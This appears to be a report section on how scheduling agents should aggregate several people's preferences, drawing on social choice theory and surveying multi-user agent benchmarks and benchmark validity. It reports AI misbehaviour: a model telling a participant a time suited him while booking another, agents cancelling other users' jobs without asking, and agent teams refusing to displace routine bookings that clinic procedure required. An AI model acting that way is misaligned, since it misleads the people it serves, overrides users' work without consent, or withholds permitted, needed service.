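An agent that maximises the total picks Monday. One that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible picks Tuesday, and one that maximises the product picks Wednesday. These are the three main rules in Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism*, a textbook chapter on combining measures of individual welfare. Moulin describes maximising the product as a sensible compromise between the other two rules. It works as one here, since Wednesday's total is only one point below Monday's and its worst-off person gets three points instead of none.

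If the time moved from Monday to Tuesday, Chi would gain five points, but Ana would lose five and Ben four. The other moves also have winners and losers. Economists call all three times Pareto optimal, meaning that no available switch would help one person without harming another.

The agent in this example has complete information, but there is still no single right answer. When a request leaves out a file name, the agent can ask the user for it. Here, questioning all three people and confirming every number in the table would not help the agent decide which day to book.

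### What each rule assumes about the points

Chi may score more generously than Ana, so Ana's 10 and Chi's 11 may not be on the same scale. The table below shows what happens if Chi's feelings about the three days stay the same but Chi's scores change.

| Chi's points for Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday | Highest total | Best for the worst-off | Highest product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 11 (as given) | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
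| 0, 2.5, 5.5 (halved) | Monday | Wednesday | Wednesday |
| 0, 10, 22 (doubled) | Wednesday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
| 10, 15, 21 (ten added to each) | Monday | Monday | Monday |

Comparing days by their total points relies on the differences between each person's scores. It assumes that a point gained by Chi makes up for a point lost by Ana, so doubling Chi's points changes the result. Adding ten to Chi's points for every day doesn't, because every day's total rises by the same amount.

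The worst-off rule requires comparing people's levels of welfare. To say that Ana, with three points, is worse off on Wednesday than Ben, with four, the agent has to assume that three of Ana's points mean less welfare than four of Ben's.

Doubling Chi's scores doubles all three products and leaves their order unchanged, a property that *Nash social welfare orderings* calls scale independence. But the order does depend on what zero means. Letting Chi's zero rule Monday out makes some sense if it means "no better than having no meeting", but it is a poor reason to reject Monday if it only means "my least favourite of the three". If Chi had given Monday two points, Monday's product would have been 180 and it would have won.

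One remedy is to give everyone the same number of points. Ana and Ben each used 18, and Chi used 16. Scaling Chi's points up to 18 raises Wednesday's total to about 19.4, so Wednesday now beats Monday, which has 19. But this remedy also assumes that all three people care equally about when they meet.

Some quantities can be compared between people. Moulin contrasts the distance from a person's home to a public facility, which is an objective fact, with a taste for a piece of cake, which has no common scale. A scheduling agent could compare minutes of travel or hours outside the working day more reliably than points for disliking Mondays. It would still have to decide whether an hour's travel is as bad for someone with a car as for someone with a broken leg.

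### What Arrow's theorem does and doesn't rule out

If the points aren't comparable, the agent might use only the order in which each person ranks the days. Ana and Ben both prefer Monday to Tuesday and Tuesday to Wednesday, and Chi has the reverse order. In pairwise votes, Monday beats each of the other days two to one, and Tuesday beats Wednesday. Majority voting therefore gives a clear ranking, with Monday first.

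It doesn't always. Suppose instead that Ben's order is Tuesday, Wednesday, Monday and Chi's is Wednesday, Monday, Tuesday. Two people now prefer Monday to Tuesday, two prefer Tuesday to Wednesday, and two prefer Wednesday to Monday. If the agent compares Monday with Tuesday first, and then the winner with Wednesday, Wednesday wins. If it starts with Tuesday and Wednesday, Monday wins. The agent could make any of the three days win by choosing which pair to compare first.

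The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets it out, he considered procedures that turn the rankings of a fixed, finite group into one collective ranking, and asked for five things:

- the procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings;
- its result is always a consistent ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle;
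- if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking;
- no one person's strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want;
- the collective order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that with at least two people and at least three options, no procedure meets all five conditions. A scheduling agent that relies on rankings must therefore violate at least one of these conditions for some group it might serve.

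The agent may still be able to make a fair choice for Ana, Ben and Chi, and some rules may still be better than others. The first condition is very demanding, and real groups often don't need it. If the options lie along a line, such as earlier to later, and each person likes them less the further they are from their favourite, then majority voting among an odd number of people always produces a consistent ranking, with the favourite of the person in the middle at the top. The original example fits this pattern, and the person in the middle favours Monday. Chi might reasonably object that the procedure, though consistent, chose a day that is worth nothing to Chi.

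The theorem also applies only to rankings, which discard how strongly people feel. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, regard using richer information as the most promising way to avoid its conclusion. But Amartya Sen showed that an impossibility result still holds if the points measure strength of feeling within each person but can't be compared between people. The three rules for points avoid Arrow's conclusion only because they rely on the assumptions that the changes to Chi's scores exposed.

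### Seniority, vetoes and exaggeration

So far Ana, Ben and Chi have counted equally, and there is a strong argument for this when they are choosing between two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes Kenneth May's proof that majority rule is the only rule that handles every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively to changes in the votes. An office may still have good reasons to use a different rule. It might give the manager extra votes, and so treat voters unequally, because the manager has to present the budget. Or it might move a meeting only if two-thirds of the attendees want to, which favors the current time, because people have already arranged their week.

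Yang and colleagues write the general problem as

$$\max_{a}\ \sum_i w_i\,U_i(a) \quad \text{subject to } a \in \mathcal{F}$$

where $a$ is the agent's action, $U_i$ is its value to person $i$, $w_i$ is that person's weight, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of permitted actions. Seniority can enter as a larger weight. If Chi is the manager and has a weight of 1.1 while the others have 1, Wednesday's total becomes 19.1 and overtakes Monday's 19. The same thing would happen if Chi simply cared 10% more, so the result alone doesn't show whether the agent deferred to Chi's rank or responded to Chi's needs.

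Job titles are also an unreliable guide to authority. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title and told the models that authority depended on who owned the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy in carrying out the right instructions was 63.6%, down from 70.3% when titles and authority agreed. The other three models' accuracy hardly changed.

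A veto removes an option from $\mathcal{F}$. If Chi has to collect a child on Monday, Monday is removed and Wednesday has the highest total. Vetoes protect people from outcomes they can't accept, but they can also rule out every option. If Ana vetoes Wednesday, Chi vetoes Monday and Ben vetoes Tuesday, the meeting doesn't happen.

They also tempt people to present a dislike as an impossibility. Each of the three rules rewards some exaggeration:

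- Under the highest total, Chi can move the meeting from Monday to Wednesday by claiming that Wednesday is worth 13 points instead of 11.
- Under the worst-off rule, Chi can move it from Tuesday to Wednesday by claiming that Tuesday is worth only two.
- Under the product rule, Ana can move it from Wednesday to Tuesday by giving Wednesday a zero, which works as a veto.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if people may hold any preferences, a ranked voting rule with three or more possible winners either lets one person decide the outcome or sometimes rewards people for submitting a false ranking. Gibbard's version of the result also covers rules in which people give points to the options.

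Some misstatements of preference are fairly innocent. Polling tools such as Doodle typically accept only a yes or no for each time, and Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *I Want It That Way*, point out that a person may not want to offer mornings unless no other time works for everyone. That person will probably answer "no" to mornings and mean "I'd rather not". Work calendars often omit personal commitments, so an agent can't reliably detect this by checking whether the slot is empty.

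### What the agent owes the person who instructed it

Suppose Ana gives the agent its instructions and asks for Monday. There is a good case for booking Monday. Ana is responsible for the meeting, may know things about Ben and Chi that the agent doesn't, and needs an assistant that follows her instructions. Lawless and colleagues note that organisers usually have more power than other participants over the meeting time, so an agent that follows Ana is in line with existing office practice.

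But Chi is the one inconvenienced and never agreed to let Ana's software decide. An agent can also arrange many more meetings than a human assistant, and if it always favours whoever typed the request, the people who organise least will keep getting the worst times. Current training may encourage this. Yang and colleagues observe that chat formats normally have a single "user" role, and that training on human preferences typically combines those preferences into one reward, so a model has no built-in way to represent several people with separate claims.

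In most cases, the agent can respect both considerations by telling Ana how her choice affects the others. It could say, "Monday is worth nothing to Chi, and Wednesday would suit Chi very well." This gives Ana a reason to reconsider, though she may know that Chi won't mind. If she still wants Monday, the agent should book it, since the decision is hers as organiser. It shouldn't quietly substitute Wednesday, even if it thinks Wednesday is fairer.

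Ana's authority to choose when to hold her meeting doesn't entitle her to have the agent delete Chi's other appointment to make room, or falsely tell Ben that Chi has agreed. Yang and colleagues recommend basing authority on explicit policies about ownership, delegation and consent, and letting people contest the assistant's decisions. That seems right for calendars, where ownership is usually clear.

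### How a benchmark could score the result

A benchmark could ignore the disagreement and score only hard constraints: every required person must be free, the room must be big enough, and nobody can be double-booked. People with different ideas of fairness can agree that a meeting has failed if a required person can't attend, and a program can check this reliably. But if Chi's zero means dislike rather than unavailability, Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday all pass. An agent that considers everyone's preferences then gets the same score as one that takes the first free slot.

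Declaring a rule in advance restores a single right answer. If the instruction is to do the best for the worst-off person, Tuesday is the only correct answer. Muses-Bench, built by Yang and colleagues, uses authority as its rule and defines in advance which requests an assistant should accept when they conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.9 out of 100 at selecting the right requests, but its accuracy in carrying out instructions fell from 94.2% when users' requests were compatible to 86.8% when they conflicted. Results like these are repeatable, and anyone who dislikes the rule can see it and argue against it.

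The drawback of stating the rule is that the benchmark then measures whether the agent follows it, while the benchmark's builder has to make the hard decision about which rule to use. Yang and colleagues accept this, and describe their work as a test of compliance with explicit policies, not of preference aggregation in general. Hiding the rule from the agent would be worse, because the score would then reward agents that happen to share the builder's values. A builder could avoid favouring one rule by stating different rules in different tasks. A few tasks could state no rule, and the benchmark could report what each agent does by default without marking it right or wrong.

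A more permissive checker would accept any outcome that can't be improved for one person without harming another. If Thursday were worth four points to each person, the checker would reject it, because all three would rather have Tuesday. This checker is attractive because it needs only each person's own ranking, not a comparison between Ana's points and Chi's, and because nobody has grounds to object to the verdict. However, Moulin notes that giving all the resources to one person typically meets this standard. A Friday worth 11 points to Ana and nothing to the others would pass, since no other day is as good for Ana. An agent that always books Ana's favourite day would pass whenever she has a single favourite, so this checker can't detect favouritism.

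The remaining option is to ask the people affected whether they accept the result. They know what the points leave out, they may change their minds once they see a concrete proposal, and their agreement has a moral weight that a formula lacks. But asking real people is slow and expensive, they may exaggerate, and another group might judge the same booking differently. Simulated people are cheaper, but their approval depends on preferences and thresholds that the builder wrote, so the builder is in effect setting the rule without saying so.

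An agent that asks people for their reasons must also keep those reasons private. Yang and colleagues tested privacy separately, with users who tried to extract protected information from a shared assistant. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. An agent that learns why Chi can't stay late on Friday may therefore have trouble keeping the reason from Ben.

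The people may not agree about the result either. If Ana and Ben accept Monday and Chi doesn't, the benchmark's designers have to decide whether two approvals out of three are enough, which again means choosing between rules. It might be better to ask all three to agree on a rule before they see the available times, when Chi doesn't yet know that the other two will want Monday.

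## Scheduling benchmarks with several people

Scheduling is a popular way to test agents on conflicts like the one between Ana, Ben and Chi, because part of the result is easy to check. For example, a program can check whether all three are free on Tuesday at ten. The rest is harder, since each calendar is private and a time that suits Ana may force Chi to cancel something. Researchers have also been writing ordinary scheduling programs for at least two decades, so agents can be compared with them.

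Benchmarks assign agents to people in two ways. In some, one assistant serves the whole group, so it hears from everyone and has to keep each person's preferences and private information separate. In others, each person has an agent that sees only that person's calendar and negotiates with the other agents.

### One assistant for the whole group

Muses-Bench, built by Yang and colleagues, includes 216 meetings for a shared assistant to arrange. In half of them (full disclosure), the participants give their availability at the start. In the other half (partial disclosure), they hold back some constraints until the assistant asks. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays the participants. The assistant is instructed to find a time that works for everyone, favor people's preferred times over their secondary ones, and finish once the group agrees.

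A run succeeds if the final time meets the constraints of every mandatory participant. A time that is everybody's second choice therefore counts the same as one that is everybody's first choice. A secondary measure compares the outcome with the best one available, but it doesn't affect the success rate.

GLM-5.3 had the highest success rate, at 80.1% (85.2% under full disclosure and 75.0% under partial disclosure). Claude Sonnet 5 scored 69.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 68.5%. Success also fell as the group grew from two people towards 20. In one blatant failure by an older model, Llama-3-70B, a participant said he could only do 11:00 or 14:00 on Wednesday because of system maintenance. The model told him it had found a time that worked for him too, but booked 10:30.

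In a control experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the same participants and constraints but had a single organiser speak for everyone. Success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points for all four models tested, with GPT-5.2 going from 63.0% to 94.4% under full disclosure. The models could evidently find a suitable time but had trouble doing so when several people were talking.

The 15 to 32 points are probably an overestimate of how much the assistant itself loses by dealing with several people, because some of the loss may come from the simulated people. When the researchers replaced DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the participants, success fell by 3 to 28 points because GPT-4o-mini didn't follow its negotiating instructions as well. One simulated organiser reading from a set of calendars also has fewer chances to go wrong than six simulated people negotiating.

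In the Muses-Bench test of conflicting instructions, users' authority determines which instructions the model should follow. Removing the other people and leaving only a top-ranked user's request raised accuracy by 11.0 points for Qwen3-30B and 5.8 for GPT-4o-mini, made no clear difference for GPT-5.2, and lowered accuracy by 7.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. So the presence of other people doesn't consistently lower accuracy when all the requests arrive in one message. It seems to matter more in a conversation, where the assistant has to remember who has answered and what they said.

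### A separate agent for each person

The scheduling part of *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the simplest test of separate agents. Five agents, each with a private calendar, have to agree on a 20-minute meeting without disclosing their whole calendars. Each of the 200 puzzles has between two and five possible answers. Any window when all five are free counts as correct, and no agent prefers one time to another.

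Even so, four small or older models succeeded only 1% to 22.5% of the time when they negotiated freely. Giving each agent a structured record of availability and rejected times raised this to between 2% and 40%. Adding fixed stages (a rough search, then proposals, then a vote) raised it to between 42% and 63.5%. The absolute rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the gains are consistent with results from long desktop tasks, where better record-keeping also helped a lot.

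*Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) adds preferences. Ten agents schedule 15 meetings of up to four people in ten one-hour slots. Each meeting has an owner who sets the time, and the agents discuss their plans on shared message boards. A meeting earns one point for each attendee who prefers the chosen slot, plus points for those who can get there, given their other meetings and the walk between buildings.

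GPT-4.1 scored 83.1 and GPT-4.1-nano scored 72.8, on a scale where 0 is the worst possible schedule and 100 is the best. GPT-4.1-nano's score overstates its performance, because it often failed to schedule some of its meetings and the researchers excluded those runs.

Terrarium uses the highest-total rule, adding everyone's points together, and treats each preference as a yes or a no. If three attendees like nine o'clock and the fourth hates it, nine o'clock gets three points, the same as if the fourth didn't much mind. The same person could lose out in meeting after meeting without affecting the score.

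### How CalBench works

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the burden a schedule places on the people in it. Each game has five agents, each with a private calendar of 16 slots, and five meetings that arrive one after another. Three of the five agents attend each meeting. A slot may be free, blocked, or taken by an errand or an earlier meeting. The agent can move an errand or earlier meeting, but incurs a penalty for doing so.

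The game generator first picks a hidden set of meeting times that works, then fills the calendars around it, so every game has a solution. The penalty for moving an errand is the same for all errands in half of the 90 games and varies in the other half.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chi have to meet. Their agents go through four phases:

1. They exchange messages. They can also contact people outside the meeting, for instance because Chi's best slot holds an earlier meeting with Dan.
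2. Any outsider they contacted may move appointments to help, so Dan's agent can move its copy of that earlier meeting.
3. The agents for Ana, Ben and Chi each submit their changes separately: one booking, plus any moves needed to clear the slot.
4. The harness checks that all three booked the same slot and that every earlier meeting still matches across calendars.

If Ana's agent writes slot 7 and Chi's writes slot 8, the meeting fails, however well the conversation went.

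A solver that can see every calendar and all five meetings works out the cheapest schedule. An agent's excess cost is the amount by which its user's cost exceeds what the solver's plan would have cost that same user:

$$C_i = \text{average over games of } \max\left(0,\; c_i^{\text{agents}} - c_i^{\text{solver}}\right)$$

The solver's plan includes only the meetings that the agents scheduled, so agents are not penalized here for failing to schedule a meeting.

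CalBench also includes four conventional scheduling programs, which exchange fixed messages instead of conversing. In the simplest, IMAP, one participant asks the others how inconvenient each slot would be, adds up their answers and chooses the slot with the lowest total. In SD-MAP, participants say only whether a proposed slot is possible. In DSM, they score a batch of proposed slots, which is large in the "welfare" version and small in the "private" version.

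### What CalBench found

The table gives the share of meetings scheduled for both kinds of game, and the other measures only for games with varied costs. Lower is better in the last three columns. "Uneven burden" is how far a person's extra cost typically lies from the group's average, and "leakage" estimates how much the other agents learned about a person's calendar.

| | Scheduled, equal costs | Scheduled, varied costs | Excess cost | Uneven burden | Leakage |
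|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.6% | 84.4% | 0.38 | 0.96 | 15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.7% | 84.2% | 0.43 | 0.91 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% | 81.7% | 0.36 | 0.75 | 8.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 93.3% | 79.3% | 0.53 | 0.66 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.2% | 78.5% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 7.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% | 77.0% | 0.24 | 0.63 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 83.2% | 76.8% | 1.49 | 1.38 | 4.6 |
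| IMAP | 100% | 100% | 0.32 | 0.67 | – |
| DSM, welfare | 100% | 99.1% | 0.46 | 0.82 | – |
| SD-MAP | 62.2% | 63.1% | 3.64 | 1.38 | – |
| DSM, private | 45.8% | 48.9% | 2.08 | 1.87 | – |

Each game had five different models. The same four played in every game, and DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama took turns as the fifth. A model's success rate therefore depends partly on its teammates, which probably makes the models look more alike than they are.

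IMAP schedules every meeting, at about the same excess cost as the better models. This reflects fairly badly on the models, but the comparison isn't quite even, because their instructions let them describe difficulty only in words, while IMAP shares every cost figure. IMAP also works only because CalBench supplies a cost for each errand. Real calendars don't list the cost of moving, for example, a dentist's appointment that someone has already rescheduled twice. Estimating such costs is a job for a language model, and CalBench doesn't test it.

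An excess cost near 0.32 doesn't indicate bad judgement, because IMAP scores 0.32 even though it picks the lowest-cost slot for each meeting as it arrives. One reason is that the solver knows about all five meetings in advance. Another is that the formula compares each person's cost with their cost in the one plan the solver chose. Suppose the group can meet on Monday if Ana moves an errand or on Tuesday if Ben moves one, at the same cost. If the solver chose Monday and the agents choose Tuesday, Ben has an excess cost even though the group's total cost is the same.

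In the games with varied costs, the agents see costs of 1, 10 and 100, because smaller differences had little effect on their behaviour in pilot runs, but the table uses costs of 1, 2 and 3. An agent choosing between moving two errands marked 10 and one marked 100 should move the two, but the table counts this as a cost of 4 instead of 3. Small differences in the excess column should therefore be given little weight, though GPT-5.4 Mini's 1.49 is too large to dismiss.

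Zou and colleagues found that sending more messages didn't reliably lower the cost of schedules. Even when an agent scheduled all its meetings, its user had some excess cost 26.3% of the time.

CalBench's main goal is the lowest total cost. Its fairness measure covers only how evenly people share any cost above that of the solver's plan. If the solver's lowest-cost plan has Ana move three errands and nobody else move any, agents that follow it get a perfect fairness score.

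### Coordination against privacy

To schedule a meeting, people have to reveal something about when they are free. CalBench measures this with an older method called Valuations of Possible States. An observer starts with a belief of 0.5 that a slot is usable, meaning no idea either way. If $b_k$ is the belief about slot $k$ after the conversation, the leakage is

$$\sum_k \left|b_k - 0.5\right|$$

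For the conventional programs, Zou and colleagues can calculate each agent's beliefs about the others from the messages. For the language models, they ask each agent after every round how those beliefs changed, and count only changes in the right direction. They also subtract an allowance for the communication that scheduling requires. These two measures of leakage aren't comparable, so the table omits leakage for the programs.

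The agents probably underreport the leakage. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as an outside judge, found about two and a half times as much in the same messages.

In the games with varied costs, the models that leaked more information also tended to schedule more meetings. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between the two is about 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. With equal costs, it is about 0.71. Seven models are too few to establish the relationship, and scheduling may cause some of the leakage, since agreeing on a meeting itself reveals something. But the conventional programs show a similar trade-off. The private version of DSM leaked nothing by its own measure and scheduled fewer than half of the meetings, while the welfare version leaked the most and scheduled almost all of them.

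The kind of information agents share also matters. GPT-5.4 Mini told the others when its user was available at least as often as other models did, but it mentioned its user's difficulties or constraints in only 6.3% of the messages checked, compared with 29.2% for the rest. The other agents therefore learned which slots were possible but not which would be difficult for its user. This may be why it had the most uneven burden of the seven models. It could have said more without breaking the rules, since the instructions allowed it to call a slot "difficult". Llama 4 Maverick leaked even less and had the most even burden, which suggests that sharing a little well-chosen information can be enough to keep the burden even.

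Speaking first is also a disadvantage. The first agent to speak about a meeting revealed roughly a quarter more information than the others, but didn't get its user a better schedule. If the same person's agent always speaks first, that person will reveal more than everyone else over time.

A shared assistant has a different privacy problem, because it already has everyone's private information and must decide who may see it. In Muses-Bench's test of this, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for protecting restricted information but only 60.4 for giving it to people who were entitled to it. GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 and 92.9, so a model can protect information almost as well without withholding so much from people entitled to it.

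### Comparing the two arrangements

CalBench and Muses-Bench differ too much for their scores to show whether a group is better off with one agent or several. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tests this directly by giving the same requests to a single coordinator that serves everyone and to a team in which each user has their own agent. Only some of the teams can exchange messages. The study has 77 scenarios, 74 of which form a benchmark called MAMUBench.

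The clinic scenarios are closest to ordinary scheduling. Urgent patients phone a fully booked clinic, and to fit one in, an agent has to move a routine appointment, then rebook and notify the displaced patient. The agent succeeds only if the urgent patient has a slot by the deadline and the displaced patient has a new one. The caller gives all the relevant facts at once in half of the scenarios, and the facts are scattered in the rest. For example, a man on warfarin phones to move a routine blood test, and an hour later his daughter, calling about her inhaler, mentions that he has just started an antibiotic that makes the test urgent. When a team of agents handles the calls, hers goes to a different agent from his.

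| Model | Facts together: coordinator | Facts together: team | Facts scattered: coordinator | Facts scattered: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |

The teams in this table could exchange messages. The GPT-5.6 Sol team did almost as well as the coordinator until the facts were scattered, so its agents mostly seem to have failed to pass on or use the information they received.

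Claude Opus 5's team, by contrast, did equally badly when the facts were together. In those scenarios, three-quarters of the patients it missed got a slot on a later day because the agents wouldn't displace a routine booking, even though the clinic's written procedure required it. Opus 5 teams scored 11.5 points higher when they couldn't exchange messages than when they could.

More explicit instructions removed the gap. When every agent was told not to put off urgent patients with alternatives, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending the call, Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3% across all scenarios. That is above the coordinator's 84.3%, but the coordinator didn't receive the new instructions and might have improved too.

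The comparison also leans towards the coordinator because Paliskara and colleagues selected clinic scenarios that a coordinator using Claude Sonnet 5 could mostly solve. This helps separate poor coordination from a lack of ability, but it leaves out any scenarios in which a coordinator struggles and a team might not.

In another set of scenarios, groups share a food order or a trip booking, and one person has a specific request, such as eating early because of medication. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent paid before reading it. The researchers reran failed episodes with and without a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73.1% of reruns with the rule and 45.5% of those without it.

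The remaining scenarios involve a shared computing budget or a queue of software changes, and the score is the total value of the completed work. In the budget scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Because the score measures only total value, it can rise even when a user loses a job and would probably object to the result.

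### The rules built into the scores

Every one of these tests has to settle what counts as a good outcome for the group, and they settle it differently.

| Test | Agents | Rule built into the score | What the agents work with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muses-Bench meetings | One for the group | Any time that all mandatory participants can make | Text conversation |
| MASBench scheduling | One per person | Any time that is free for everyone | Text calendars and a group chat |
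| Terrarium meetings | One per person | Highest total of attendance and preference points | Text, message boards and a booking command |
| CalBench | One per person | Lowest total cost, compared with a solver | Text calendars, messages and booking commands |
| MAMUBench clinic | Both arrangements | Medical urgency first, then a new slot for the displaced patient | Simulated booking, phone and text-message tools |
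| MAMUBench group bookings | Both arrangements | One person's request must survive | A simulated shared order or booking |
| MAMUBench computing budget | Both arrangements | Highest total value of completed work | Simulated commands for managing jobs |

None of these benchmarks scores a schedule by how the worst-off person fares, beyond requiring that no mandatory attendee be left out. An agent trained on Terrarium or CalBench would learn to make one person worse off whenever the others together gain slightly more than that person loses.

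None of the tests uses real calendar or mail software either. The clinic comes closest, with a shared appointment book, patient records and callbacks, but its agents reach these through commands and never see a screen. This makes the tests cheaper to run and rules out failures caused by the interface, such as trouble with a date picker. It also means that nobody has measured how well agents negotiate and operate the software at the same time, for instance by finding Chi's objection halfway down an email thread and then moving the right entry in a recurring series.

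### What the scheduling tests leave out

People in these tests don't change their minds. A Muses-Bench participant may reveal a constraint late or make a counteroffer, but the checker uses availability that was fixed from the start. In CalBench, an agent can move an earlier meeting, but the importance of each errand stays the same. Real participants often accept a time and later say it no longer works. The agent then has to decide whether to reopen an agreement that others have already planned around.

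The meetings in these benchmarks also leave out differences in authority. Muses-Bench tests authority and scheduling separately, and its meetings distinguish only between mandatory and optional participants. CalBench and Terrarium count everyone equally. In an office, Chi might be the manager whose preference usually prevails, or the client whose time nobody wants to waste, and the agent would often have to work this out from how people write to each other.

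The conversations are short as well. The stronger models in Muses-Bench find a valid time in fewer than four turns, and the clinic scenarios cover a single morning. Arranging a meeting by email can take a week and involve reminders, tentative holds and an out-of-office reply from someone who has to attend. Agents already lose details over a few hundred steps of ordinary desktop work, so a week of correspondence could well be harder than anything in these benchmarks. One obstacle to testing this is the number of tokens required. Paliskara and colleagues report that a single run of MAMUBench's 74 scenarios with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens.

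CalBench also assumes that everyone tells the truth, so it can't show whether personal assistants would exaggerate their users' constraints to get them a better meeting time.

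## How well benchmark scores predict real work

A company that wants an agent to arrange its meetings might look at CalBench and pick the model with the lowest excess cost. This makes sense only if the model would also do well with the company's own calendars, where nobody has assigned a cost to each errand. A test has what psychologists call predictive validity if those who score higher on it later do better at what it is meant to predict.

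Benchmark scores can rank agents correctly without predicting how often they will succeed at real work. Suppose one agent completes 80% of a benchmark's tasks and another completes 60%, but at a company they complete 40% and 25% of their jobs. A manager who relied on the scores would choose the better agent, but it would finish only half as many jobs as the manager expected.

Results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025, show how much scores can vary between tests. Two of these results come from tests in which people judged the work. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked users to judge agents on tasks the users had set. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a trial in which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety gave agents real freelance projects in areas such as product design and data analysis. A panel of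 40 judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the results.

| Test | What counts as success | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| WebChoreArena, simulated sites | The chore is done | 36.8% |
| TheAgentCompany | Every checkpoint is met | 30.3% |
| WebChoreArena, real sites | The chore is done | 24.3% |
| Computer Agent Arena | The user who set the task calls it correct | 11.8% |
| Freelance projects | A reasonable client would accept the work | 0.8% |

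The table can't explain why the scores differ, because the tasks and harnesses vary from row to row and a freelance project is much bigger than a web chore. But it does show that a client who knows an agent "completes 30% of office tasks" can infer very little about how it will do on the next piece of work. The best agent in the freelance trial, Manus, scored only 2.5%, though that was in October 2025 and agents have improved a lot since.

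Agents' rankings are also harder to predict when the best agents have similar scores near the top of a test, as they now do on OSWorld-Verified. Their scores still differ on harder tests. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports on 18 models that worked through simulated nine-hour days, with changing responsibilities and company rules to follow. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 completed fewer than 20%.

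### Why a score may not carry over

Benchmark tasks may differ from real work. *OSWorld 2.0* explains that companies rarely publish complete workflows, because these involve sensitive data and private software, so public material tends towards introductory tutorials. Over 40% of its tasks involve research, education or creative production, a mix unlike the work of most offices.

There is no single correct mix of fields, however. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise two broad benchmarks, OpenAI's GDPval and Agents' Last Exam, for choosing fields by their share of GDP or from O\*NET, the US government's classification of occupations. They argue that AI's impact is uneven and that many tasks can't justify the price of the best models, so a benchmark of frontier models should concentrate on the fields where those models matter most. Their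 own benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. That is reasonable for tracking frontier models, but a town council choosing an agent would probably learn more from the two broader benchmarks.

Another possible cause is missing context. An employee knows where last year's version of a report is and which client hates surprises. Most benchmarks either put such facts in the instructions or use tasks that don't need them. In a February 2026 report listed by the reference site Longterm Wiki, Florian Brand and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI expect progress on "economic value" benchmarks to correlate with economic usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation. OSWorld 2.0 supplies some context through its fictional users' workspaces, and MyPCBench, also from 2026, does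 so by centring on one person's files and accounts.

Scoring can be too lenient or too narrow. A program can pass a chart because its numbers are right, even if nobody can read it, which makes the agent look better than it is. False failures make an agent look worse than it is. Problems with benchmarks seem to be common. In October 2026, Epoch AI published verdicts on four benchmarks, rating one as verified and three as flawed (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

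Finally, developers may train a model towards the test, even without having the answers. Practising on thousands of similar tasks can raise the model's score by more than it raises its skill. The best way to check for this is to change the tasks.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI has tried to avoid most of these problems by testing agents on its own staff's work. *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes the first test, which used the work of one researcher, Anson Ho. The idea was to pick tasks that people do regularly at work, see how well AI does them, and check again as it improves. The agents failed all of Ho's tasks, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

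In October 2026, Epoch AI reported on a larger version with six models and 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart write that each model received roughly the context a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

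In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored models' work with a rubric based on the standards that Epoch AI applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that the organisation could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, but Hong, Burnham and Bye report that all of the work at that level would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

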